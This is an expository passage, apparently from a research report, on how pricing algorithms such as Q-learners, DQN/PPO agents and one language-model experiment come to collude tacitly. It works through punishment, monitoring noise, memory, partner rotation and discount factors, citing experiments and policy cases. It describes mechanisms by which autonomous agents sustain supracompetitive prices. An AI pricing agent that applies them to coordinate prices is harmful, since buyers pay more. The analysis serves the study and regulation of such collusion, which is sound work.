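People cooperate less when they know when a game will end, though still more than backward induction predicts. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared prisoner's dilemmas of one, two or four rounds with games that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average. In the four-round comparison, nearly half of the players cooperated in the first round when the end was random, and about a third did when it was fixed. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to about a tenth in the fixed games, roughly the level in one-round games, but it was still much higher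 in the games with a random end.

With experience, people slowly move towards the backward-induction prediction of defecting in every round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones with games of four and eight rounds. Players learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and with practice they defected earlier. How much they cooperated at the start varied with the payoffs and the length of the game, neither of which should matter under backward induction. The size of the basin of attraction of always defecting explained an important part of this variation, as it does in games with random endings.

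Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether doubt about the partner's type explains cooperation, and found that this explanation predicted people's behaviour well. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which strategies spread according to their success. Defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, but partial cooperation could last for long periods first.

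### Learning to collude before the flight leaves

Airlines face a natural end date, because an unsold seat is worth nothing after departure. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025) simulated two airlines selling seats on the same route over 20 rounds. Each started with 8,800 seats and saw the previous round's prices, both airlines' remaining seats and the time left. Limited seats make undercutting less attractive, because an airline close to selling out cannot serve many extra customers. The seat limit raised the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, compared with a monopoly price of 1.93.

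The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents with each of two methods, DQN and PPO. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and its agents trained for 50,000 episodes. PPO directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, and its agents needed only 1,000 episodes. Under both methods, prices settled near the competitive level while the agents were still experimenting heavily, then rose together. The PPO pairs ended at 0.43 and the DQN pairs at 0.23 on a collusion index similar to the profit gain Δ. The price grid included the exact competitive price, so rounding cannot explain these figures.

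DQN agents raised their prices gradually during an episode and cut them shortly before departure. They had apparently learned that late price cuts go unpunished, but had not extended that reasoning back to the start of the episode. PPO agents, by contrast, started high, slowly undercut each other and still priced above the competitive level at the end. Both types of agent colluded more in longer episodes, which fits the idea that punishment needs time to work.

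With the clock hidden, the agents' collusion index fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. It should have risen if knowing the end date was what held collusion back. However, the agents could still see how many seats were left, which is a fairly good guide to how much time remained.

It is less clear that the threat of punishment kept these prices high. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price, the other responded only mildly, and both soon returned to high prices. Over the whole episode, the agent that cut its price neither gained nor lost and its rival lost 0.2%, so the punishment was a weak deterrent. The agents' responses did become more competitive after a price cut, which is some sign of punishment, but imperfect learning may explain much of the result.

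### How training reconnects separate episodes

Two airlines on the same route remain rivals after sales for one flight end, because they sell another flight the next day. If their agents remember the previous flight, they can punish a late price cut as soon as the next sale opens. Suppose the cable shops from the first section competed in 20-day seasons. A price cut on the last day would gain a shop $35, but a whole season of competitive prices in response would cost it 20 × $50 = $1,000. The cut would pay only if the shop valued a dollar in the next season at less than 3.5 cents.

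The simulated airlines had no such memory. Each episode began afresh, and the agents were trained to maximize profit only up to departure. But the weights of their neural networks carried over between episodes. If one agent cuts its price in an episode, the rival's training data change, and so do the rival's prices in later episodes, which the first agent then trains against. Over thousands of episodes, the two can settle on high prices that work well against each other and charge them from the first round. PPO agents did this, as did DQN agents in a version without stock limits. Wiping an agent's memory between episodes would not prevent this, because the weights store what it has learned about pricing.

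This is closer to two agents getting used to each other than to restoring a future beyond the episode, because their objective still gives them no reason to avoid punishment in a later episode. Consistent with this, PPO agents competed throughout when they were trained on many parallel episodes, which made the learning signal noisier and probably made it harder to adapt to a particular rival.

### Changing partners

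If collusion depends on a familiar partner, changing partners every round could discourage it, because an agent need not worry about retaliation from the rival it has just cheated. Other agents may still retaliate, however.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, analysed a group whose members meet at random and do not recognise each other. Each cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. One betrayal creates two defectors, and their number can at most double each round. In a group of 100, defection takes at least six further rounds to reach everyone, and the agent that started it can exploit cooperators in the meantime. Sustaining cooperation in a larger group therefore requires more patient members.

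The weakness is that an agent that has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would help to destroy the cooperation it benefits from. Kandori's solution works when cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's payoff enough to make forgiveness unattractive. Ellison (1994) showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without this condition. If all players see the same random signal, they can also use it to end the punishment together, so a single mistake need not end cooperation permanently.

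Collusion is easier to enforce if agents can see how a new partner behaved in the past, because they can then punish a cheat directly. Rotating partners is therefore a stronger control when agents are anonymous and cannot see each other's records.

These equilibria require a whole population to follow the same rule, which agents that learn by trial and error may never discover. To test how much coordination carries over to a new partner, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of Q-learners that had finished learning, swapped the partners and switched off random experimentation. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, not far above the 12% that the price grid alone can produce, so coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair.

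The profit gain then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, at a profit gain somewhat below the original. When the researchers switched experimentation back on, the agents returned to the original level.

Whether rotation works therefore depends on how often it happens. The original learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so relearning takes tens of thousands. For agents that reprice every hour, that is more than a year, so changing partners annually could keep prices fairly low. Agents that act every second could relearn to collude in about a day. Software that learns faster than Q-learning, or that can already coordinate with unfamiliar agents when deployed, would have to change partners even more often.

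## What agents must be able to see

Changing partners weakens punishment partly because a new rival may not know what an agent did before. A familiar rival may not know either, in which case it can't punish the agent for it.

### Price cuts that go unnoticed

Suppose two agents play grim trigger, but each detects a deviation by the other only with probability ρ. An agent that deviates once gains g in that round. If its rival detects the deviation, the agent loses L in every later round, and those losses are worth δL/(1−δ) today. Cooperation holds if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

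$$g \;\le\; \rho\,\frac{\delta L}{1-\delta} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{g}{g+\rho L}$$

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* derives the same threshold for two sellers, assuming that there are no false alarms. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40, a deviation gains g = 10 and each round of punishment costs L = 15, which gives:

| Chance of detecting a deviation (ρ) | Critical δ | Effective horizon needed |
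|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.7 rounds |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 3.7 rounds |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 14.3 rounds |

Patience and observation are therefore substitutes. The total weight an agent puts on future rounds, δ/(1−δ), must be at least g/(ρL), so halving the chance of detection, ρ, doubles the weight required.

This makes it hard to stop patient agents from colluding by restricting what they see. At δ = 0.95, cooperation survives in this game if agents detect one deviation in 28. The firm from the first section, which borrows at 5% a year and reprices daily, would need to detect only about one in 11,000. Restricting observation is more effective when agents are impatient. At δ = 0.6, they must detect 44% of deviations to keep cooperating.

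A seller's temptation to cut prices depends on its rival's ρ, because the rival does the punishing. Suppose one shop sees every price cut and the other sees only 5% of them. The first shop is more tempted to cut prices because its rival usually won't notice, so it needs a δ of 0.93, while the second needs only 0.40. Hiding prices from one agent can therefore be enough to break up collusion. When experimenters hid a rival's prices from one language model, prices fell from 22% above the competitive benchmark to 7% above it.

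However, hiding a rival's price does not always lower ρ. The two shops with differentiated products have a monopoly price of $150, at which each sells 75 units. If one makes its most profitable cut, to $112.50, the other's sales drop to about 56 units. When demand is steady, the other can work out the exact cut from that drop. Hiding the price keeps an agent from detecting a cut only if its sales also fluctuate for other reasons.

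### Bad luck that looks like cheating

Random fluctuations also create false alarms. Stigler made this problem central to the economics of cartels in his 1964 paper *A Theory of Oligopoly*. As Clarke (1983) summarizes it, cheating is hard to detect because an apparent secret price cut may be an outlying observation. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler had in mind sellers that keep their prices private but can see how much each one sells.

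Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the reverse case, where firms choose quantities in private and everyone sees the market price. A low price might mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms in their model keep output low while the price stays above some level. When it falls below that level, they start a price war for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

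In such an equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war starts with a chance fall in demand, and all the firms know this. They still have to fight, because if they excused a low price whenever demand was probably the cause, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

The cost of these wars is easy to work out in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a bad signal appears with probability ρ = 0.25 when someone defects and with probability f = 0.05 when nobody does. Defecting raises the risk of punishment by 0.20, so a punishment that costs the defector 50 points is just enough to cancel the gain of 10. But cooperating agents suffer the same punishment 5% of the time, which costs them 2.5 points a round. The best average payoff is therefore 37.5 instead of 40. In general the cost is gf/(ρ−f), and the critical discount factor under grim trigger becomes

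$$\delta^* = \frac{g}{g(1-f)+(\rho-f)L}$$

| False alarms per round (f), with ρ = 0.25 | Critical δ | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 37.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 33.3 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 25 |

In the last row, cooperation is worth no more than defecting all the time. Patience does not help, because the loss from false alarms does not depend on δ. So false alarms can stop even very patient agents from colluding, which missed detections alone cannot do. The calculation assumes that a punishment hurts both agents equally. If agents could punish by shifting profit from the suspect to its rival, they would waste less profit.

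False alarms also explain why Green and Porter's price wars end. With δ = 0.95 and f = 0.05, agents playing grim trigger would average 32.7 points, because the first false alarm, after 20 rounds on average, ends cooperation permanently. A five-round war is long enough to deter cheating and raises the average to 37.3. Occasional price collapses may keep prices high the rest of the time, so a regulator who sees them should not conclude that the sellers are competing.

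### When more frequent information hurts

If agents see each other's prices accurately, faster reactions help them collude, because a seller that undercuts the others has less time to profit. If the information is noisy, faster reactions can instead make collusion harder.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter gaps between decisions, and a shorter delay before information arrives. The three are equivalent when players observe everything. When observation is noisy, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shortening the gaps or the delay makes it harder if the interest rate is already low.

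To see why a delay can help, suppose the two agents in the example receive their signals in pairs, every second round, and punish only if both signals are bad. When nobody defects, both are bad with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. A single defection raises the probability to 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, an increase of 0.01, so the punishment must take away 1,000 points to cancel the 10-point gain from defecting. Cooperating agents then lose an average of 0.0025 × 1,000 = 2.5 points every two rounds, half as much as before. Only agents with a δ of about 0.99 have 1,000 points to lose, so only patient agents benefit. A platform that released noisy market data weekly instead of daily might help such agents collude, if they had no other way to follow the market during the week.

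By contrast, sellers who see noisy information continuously may be unable to collude. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of collusion under imperfect monitoring with flexible production*, prove that two firms cannot collude at all if they sell identical goods, compete in quantities, receive noisy information continuously without sudden events, and can respond to it quickly. The result holds even if the firms can pay each other.

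As a rough example, suppose a seller gains 10 points a day by cheating, and collusion is worth 15 points a day more than competition. A full day of cheating moves a public signal by two standard deviations of its daily noise, and the sellers start a price war whenever the signal is two standard deviations worse than expected.

| Observations and reactions per day | Effect of cheating on one observation | Cost of false alarms per day |
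|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 standard deviations | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 standard deviations | 5.2 |
| 256 | 0.125 standard deviations | 30 |

When the interval is 16 times shorter, the effect of cheating is 16 times smaller but the noise is only four times smaller, so cheating is harder to distinguish from chance. At 256 observations a day, false alarms lose the sellers twice what they gain from collusion. The sellers could wait for a more extreme signal, say five standard deviations, which would reduce the loss from false alarms to about 11 points a day. But cheating would then trigger a price war so rarely that only a loss of about 150,000 points could deter it, which is 27 years of the gains from collusion at 15 points a day.

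The sellers also cannot solve this by agreeing to judge the whole day's data in the evening. A seller who has seen good results by noon knows that a price war is unlikely and can cheat all afternoon. The delay in the earlier example worked because neither agent could see the first signal before choosing its second action.

People seem to face at least part of this difficulty. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo ran a laboratory market with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. With noisy prices, the ability to react quickly no longer made collusion easier.

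The protection this gives real buyers depends on the market. Many online sellers don't need to infer anything from noisy signals. Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query, as Calvano and colleagues note. The theory is more relevant to markets such as electricity and finance, where traders see prices but not which trader took which action.

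### Learners that see only the market price

In theory, noise should reduce collusion, but the theory does not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error could discover Green and Porter's strategies. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of Q-learners in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Each agent chose how much to produce, had a discount factor of δ = 0.95, and remembered only the last market price. Demand was randomly high or low in each round, so about a third of the possible prices did not reveal what the rival had produced.

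The agents reached a profit gain of 76%. To find out how much the poor view of the rival had cost them, the researchers also ran markets with steady demand and markets where both outputs were visible:

| | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see both outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Agents see only the market price | 90% | 76% |

Random demand lowered the profit gain by about 4 percentage points when outputs were visible and by 13 when they were not. Noisy observation accounts for the 9-point difference. With much larger swings in demand, this effect roughly doubled, but the profit gain was still 72%.

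The small effect makes sense given how patient these agents were. It weakens the case for a policy the researchers had in mind, suppressing data about rivals' prices or outputs. In this experiment, replacing the rival's output with a noisy market price left most of the collusion in place. With steady demand, the change increased profits from 84% to 90%. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that having fewer possible observations gave the agents more practice with each one, or led them to simpler strategies that were easier to coordinate.

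Punishment seems to have sustained these profits. When the researchers forced one agent to overproduce, the other raised its output too, and both gradually returned to their earlier levels. The reaction was milder when demand was high, because low demand alone could have produced the same price. The agents also fought price wars after negative demand shocks, as firms do in Green and Porter's model.

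An agent that remembers only one round cannot count how long a price war has lasted, so the agents could not use Green and Porter's exact strategy. Instead, they increased output after a low price, but by a small enough amount that the next price was somewhat higher. They responded more mildly to that price, which raised the price again, and so on until the war ended. The current price thus indicated how far the war had progressed.

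These agents' strategies also transferred better to new partners. Swapping partners cut their profit gain from 75% to about 40%, a smaller drop than for Calvano and colleagues' price-setting agents, and the gain was back above 60% within a few thousand rounds. A strategy based on the market price may depend less on a particular rival's habits. If so, hiding individual behaviour could make rotating partners less effective at limiting collusion.

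### No memory and longer memory

An agent with no memory cannot punish a rival for defecting, however well it observes the rival's actions. In the formula this is the same as ρ = 0, and no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain collusion. When Calvano and colleagues removed their agents' one round of memory, the profit gain dropped from 85% to slightly more than the 12% that the price grid alone can produce. Removing memory reduced collusion far more than adding noise did in the quantity-setting market.

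The effect of remembering a few rounds instead of one is less clear. Calzolari and colleagues gave their agents two rounds of memory and found almost no change. With three rounds, the profit gain fell to 64.5%. They think this happened because each agent had a larger table to fill in. More memory makes more strategies possible but makes each one harder to learn. With 37 possible prices and 15 possible outputs, the table has 555 entries for one round of memory, about 20,500 for two and about 760,000 for three.

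In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) reach a different conclusion about another kind of learner. Each agent holds a belief about its rivals' strategies, chooses a near-best response to that belief, and tests the belief against what it observes. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still sometimes draws a new one, but less often when it expects higher profits.

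This last rule makes unprofitable outcomes short-lived, because the agent with the lowest expected profit is the most likely to try something new and disrupt the others' play. When such experiments and testing errors are very rare, the agents spend nearly all their time in the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off agent the highest expected profit. Competing in every round is still an equilibrium, but the process favours collusion if a collusive equilibrium is more profitable for every firm.

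Longer memory cannot reduce the worst-off agent's expected profit in this process. An agent that remembers six rounds can ignore the oldest, so it can still use any strategy that relies on the last five. Longer memory therefore adds equilibria without removing any, and the process selects the one that is best for the worst-off agent. Wang and Wu also prove that every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the lowest profit any firm earns in competition, provided that patience is high enough, memory is long enough, monitoring is accurate enough and the learning settings are suitable. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit they could each earn by all producing the same amount.

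In the proof, firms punish cheating for a fixed number of rounds, and their memory must be long enough for the total losses to exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating gains 10 and each round of punishment costs the cheater 15, one round is enough. If cheating gains 100, the firms must remember seven rounds.

The two results are compatible. Wang and Wu describe where learning ends up, however long that takes, while the 64.5% comes from agents that stopped learning after a finite amount of practice. Wang and Wu's method also requires a model of the market, coordinated learning phases and repeated restarts, and they concede that longer memory makes it hard to scale. But a designer should not rely on the drop at three rounds. It probably occurs because a lookup table's 760,000 entries must be filled in separately, which software that generalises from one situation to similar ones would not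 have to do.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary Q-learners with limited memory can learn to sustain almost any outcome that a folk theorem for such agents allows, if they are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately. But the proof has them start close to the equilibrium in question, so it does not show how likely they are to find it on their own.

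### How not seeing rivals can raise prices

All of this concerns high prices that depend on punishment. Agents that cannot see their rivals may still set high prices because they misjudge their customers.

In the earlier example of shops with differentiated products, a shop that charges p against a rival's price of q sells 150 − p + 0.5q units. Each shop's software might have no data on the rival and estimate demand only from the shop's own prices and sales. If the two shops happen to raise and lower their prices together, a $1 increase appears to reduce a shop's sales by only half a unit, because the rival's increase adds half a unit back. The software then estimates demand as 150 − 0.5p, and the best price for that demand is $150, the monopoly price.

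What matters is how closely the prices move together. If the rival's price rises on average by r dollars whenever a shop raises its own by one, prices settle at 150/(1.5 − 0.5r):

| Movement in rival's price per dollar (r) | Price at which both shops settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 (competitive benchmark) |
| 0.5 | $120 |
| 1 | $150 (monopoly) |

Each shop charges the price that looks best for today based on its own data, without punishing the other or giving any weight to the future.

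Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied sellers of this type in *Learning and Pricing with Models that Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand, prices could converge to the competitive level, the joint monopoly level, or other levels that depended on where they started. Calvano and colleagues call such outcomes "collusion by mistake".

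In that work, two sellers had to be using a poor model of demand. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) showed how standard price experiments can produce the correlation by themselves. Its sellers had no data on rivals and used bandit algorithms, which try different prices and gradually favour those that have earned the most. When sales were very noisy, the algorithms' experiments were effectively unrelated and prices ended up near the competitive level. When sales were a clear guide to profit, the algorithms began changing prices in step, underestimated how many customers a price increase would lose, and settled at higher prices, sometimes the monopoly price.

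Noise therefore has a similar effect here to its effect on tacit collusion, but for a different reason. Hiding competitors' prices affects the two differently, because it makes punishment harder but also prevents a seller from adjusting its estimate for its rival's price. A designer who withholds those prices should make sure that the agents choose their experimental prices independently of each other.

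Knowing less about buyers can also raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination*, Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) simulated Q-learners without memory that received signals of varying precision about what each buyer would pay. The agents charged more than the competitive price, and the less they knew, the more they colluded, as measured by profit. Prices stayed high because the agents failed to learn to undercut, not because they feared punishment, since none of them could remember a price cut. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents came close to competing, but Xu, Zhang and Zhao's result suggests that removing memory is not a reliable safeguard in every market.

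### What happened when governments published prices

Governments have sometimes instead made rivals' prices easier to see. In 1993 the Danish competition authority, hoping to encourage competition, began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. In their 1997 paper *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard report that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They found little support for a business upturn or a shortage of capacity as the explanation. The published prices let a supplier find out who had undercut it, whereas buyers had previously negotiated discounts that other suppliers could not see, much as in Stigler's account.

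Starting in 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website. It introduced the rule region by region, which makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from other changes. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that margins rose by roughly a tenth on average. Drivers could also use the website, and margins rose less where they searched more.

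The concrete figure is a change in prices and the petrol figure a change in margins, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Neither study observed the threat of punishment, and people set the prices in both markets. But the two cases suggest that it matters who receives the information. Concrete suppliers had more use for a list of their rivals' discounts than buyers did, whereas drivers who checked the website could switch to a cheaper station. Rules can stop competitors from pooling private data, the issue in the US Justice Department's case against the rental-pricing firm RealPage, and still leave prices visible to customers. However, a rival's software can read publicly posted prices as easily as a customer can.

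## What the discount factor does to agents that learn by trial and error

The thresholds for δ describe agents that understand the game they are playing. An agent that learns by trial and error uses δ to update its estimates, without ever calculating a threshold. Lowering δ changes how such an agent learns as well as how much it values later profits.

### The Q-learning rule

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation, or *state*, and a column for each action. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round and the action is the agent's next price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each round, the agent updates the one entry it has just used:

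$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the state it has reached, and α is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a new estimate, which is the sum of π and the discounted value of s′.

That last term lets an agent learn that a price cut can be punished. Suppose a cable shop's agent earns $185 by cutting its price and then lands in a price war. The entries for the price-war state are low, so the entry for cutting the price falls too. With δ = 0 the term disappears. The agent then records only what each price earned that day, and it can't learn to connect a price cut with the price war that follows, however long it trains.

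The discount factor also affects how fast new information displaces old. Suppose an agent earns the same profit every round and stays in the same state. The best entry for the next state is then the entry it is updating, and the rule simplifies to

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \left[1-\alpha(1-\delta)\right]Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\pi$$

Each update therefore removes a share α(1−δ) of the old estimate, which is the weight Calvano and colleagues give for new information in a steady state. With their usual learning rate of 0.15, it varies a lot with δ:

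| δ | Weight of new information | Updates needed to halve an old error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 0.0015 | 462 |

A short-sighted learner revises its estimates quickly. This can hurt it while its rival is still experimenting, because a few of the rival's random prices can outweigh much of what it had learned.

An experimenter could try to isolate the effect of patience by lowering α along with δ. At δ = 0.35, α would have to be about 0.0115 to keep the weight of new information at 0.0075. But each entry's arbitrary starting value would then still have a weight of 79% after 20 updates, compared with 4% at α = 0.15, so the agents would need far more practice.

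### Calvano and colleagues' experiment

Q-learners have to try prices that look bad to find out whether they are. Calvano and colleagues' agents chose a random price with probability e^(−βt) in round t. In the version they studied most closely, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the agents still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million. Each of the 1,000 pairs of agents trained until both agents' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

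These pairs produced the 85% profit gain mentioned earlier. The gain stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of α and β. In about half of the pairs, neither agent could have earned more against the other's final strategy. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2% of the profit available to it, so poor optimisation does not explain the high prices.

The researchers then forced one agent in each pair to make the price cut that would earn it the most that round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the agent that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic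 Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that such punishments sustain the high prices.

When the forced cut was small, both agents then charged even less than the deviator had been forced to charge. Calvano and colleagues point out that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. They never observed grim trigger, in which an agent punishes a deviation for ever. Such an agent would be stuck in a price war as soon as either side tried a low price at random, so learning favours strategies that can restart cooperation.

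The researchers trained pairs of agents at different values of δ. As δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80% to 16%, and a gain of about 12% could come from rounding on the price grid. Under grim trigger, agents need a δ of about 0.40 to sustain the monopoly price, so the theory is roughly right about where most of the collusion disappears. However, the gain began falling at values of δ well above that threshold. One likely reason is that the learned punishments were short and mild, and milder punishments deter only more patient agents.

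As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues believe this happens because a lower δ speeds up updating, which makes learning worse when agents experiment a lot. If so, making these agents fully myopic would be no better than setting δ = 0.35, and could raise prices a little.

The gain also fell when δ was very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly. At δ = 0.999, a steady $150 a day is worth $150,000 in the table, and the extra $35 from a price cut adds only 0.02% to that. A learner can easily miss such small differences and needs thousands of updates to correct an old error. A drop in collusion at very high δ therefore comes from a weakness of the learning method, and might not occur with a better one.

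*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) repeats the experiment at six discount factors, with 1,800 runs in total. The average collusion index rises from 0.20 at δ = 0.1 to 0.65 at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.1, the agents consistently played at or near the Nash equilibrium, so an index of 0.20 does not necessarily indicate collusion.

Learning difficulties can also be mistaken for an effect of the market. At δ = 0.95, the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Theory predicts that more sellers make collusion harder, but each agent's table also grew from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to experiment, the gain rose to nearly 75%, so about half of the drop from two sellers to three came from having too little time to experiment.

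### The same learners in a prisoner's dilemma

When agents can choose among 15 prices, their strategies are too varied to sort into types. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, in which each player receives R if both cooperate. They trained 1,000 pairs for each combination of three values of R and four values of δ. For comparison, they used earlier laboratory data and recruited 240 people to play the four games with the highest values of R and δ.

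The first figure in each cell is how often the learners cooperated, and the second is how often people did:

| δ | R = 32 (critical δ 0.72) | R = 40 (critical δ 0.40) | R = 48 (critical δ 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.35% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

The human figures cover every round, so some are lower than the first-round figures given earlier.

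These learners needed much more patience than the theory requires. They almost never cooperated at R = 48 and δ = 0.5, even though this δ is far above the critical value. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better in difficult cases because they have practised cooperation all their lives and can guess what a partner intends.

It would be risky to conclude that δ = 0.75 is low enough to prevent collusion whenever R is 40 or less, because the results also depend on how much the agents practise. In the table above, each entry of an agent's table received about 20 random visits during training. The researchers also tried 1,000 visits, which at R = 40 gave:

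| δ | Cooperation with 20 visits | Cooperation with 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.35% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 85% |

More practice made these learners respond more sharply to δ. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 cut cooperation by about three quarters. But at R = 48, the same change reduced cooperation only from 91% to 81%, so the δ at which cooperation breaks down has to be found separately for each game.

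With R = 40 and δ held at 0.90, raising the learning rate α from 0.15 to 0.25 cut cooperation from about 40% to about 20%. This supports Calvano and colleagues' suggestion that part of δ's effect on a Q-learner has nothing to do with patience.

More practice also reversed the effect of longer memory. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, remembering two rounds instead of one reduced cooperation from 55% to 45% with 20 visits, but raised it from 85% to 97% with 1,000. This is another reason not to rely on longer memory to hinder collusion.

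### Cooperating without a threat

At R = 48, cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, because the share of learners using a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift-lose-shift* rose from 56% to 64%. This strategy cooperates only if both agents defected in the previous round. Two agents that follow it therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 36.5 points per round instead of the 48 they would earn by always cooperating.

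This strategy does not punish defection. If one agent defects when both were due to cooperate, it earns 50 instead of 48, and its partner defects in the next round, as it would have done anyway. An agent that follows the strategy therefore forgoes 2 points every two rounds, a loss small enough for a learner to overlook. At R = 40 the loss is 10 points, and fewer than one learner in ten followed the strategy.

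Another common strategy, *win-stay-lose-shift*, cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the previous round. After a defection, both agents defect once and then cooperate again. At R = 40, the defector gains 10 points and then loses 15 in the round of punishment, which is enough to cancel the gain if δ is at least 0.67. At R = 32, it gains 18 points and loses only 7, so the punishment is too weak at any δ. Win-stay-lose-shift became the most common strategy in the games with high R and δ once the learners had enough practice.

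People in those games mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which together made up 83–95% of their estimated strategies. The learners hardly ever used grim trigger when they kept the same partner.

This changed when Kasberger and colleagues put the learners in groups of ten and randomly assigned new partners after each game, as laboratories usually do with people. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or more. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Here δ was also the chance of another round with the same partner, so lowering it made partners change more often, from every 20 rounds on average at δ = 0.95 to every two at δ = 0.5. The researchers caution that training in groups took longer, which may explain some of the difference.

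### Patience when demand rises and falls

Since booms make undercutting more tempting, sellers may be patient enough to collude in a slump but not in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) developed this argument in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested it on pairs of Q-learners that could see current demand before setting prices.

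The two sellers in Ye's market sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce. At a price p, buyers take 6 − p units in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally likely in every round. If both sellers always charge 3, each earns 4.5 in a slump and 10.5 in a boom, or 7.5 on average. A seller that undercuts slightly in a boom gains 10.5 by taking the other half of the market, but under grim trigger it loses 7.5 in every later round. The critical discount factor is therefore 10.5/(10.5 + 7.5), or 0.583. For undercutting in a slump, it is 4.5/(4.5 + 7.5), or 0.375.

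Above 0.583, the theory predicts higher prices in booms than in slumps, and below it the reverse. Ye varied δ from 0.60 to 0.99, with 1,000 runs at each value. At the low end, the most common outcome was a constant price near 0.5, which is a competitive equilibrium on Ye's price grid. The most common patterns at two higher values were:

| δ | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Share of monopoly profit |
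|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 40% |
| 0.96 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 81% |

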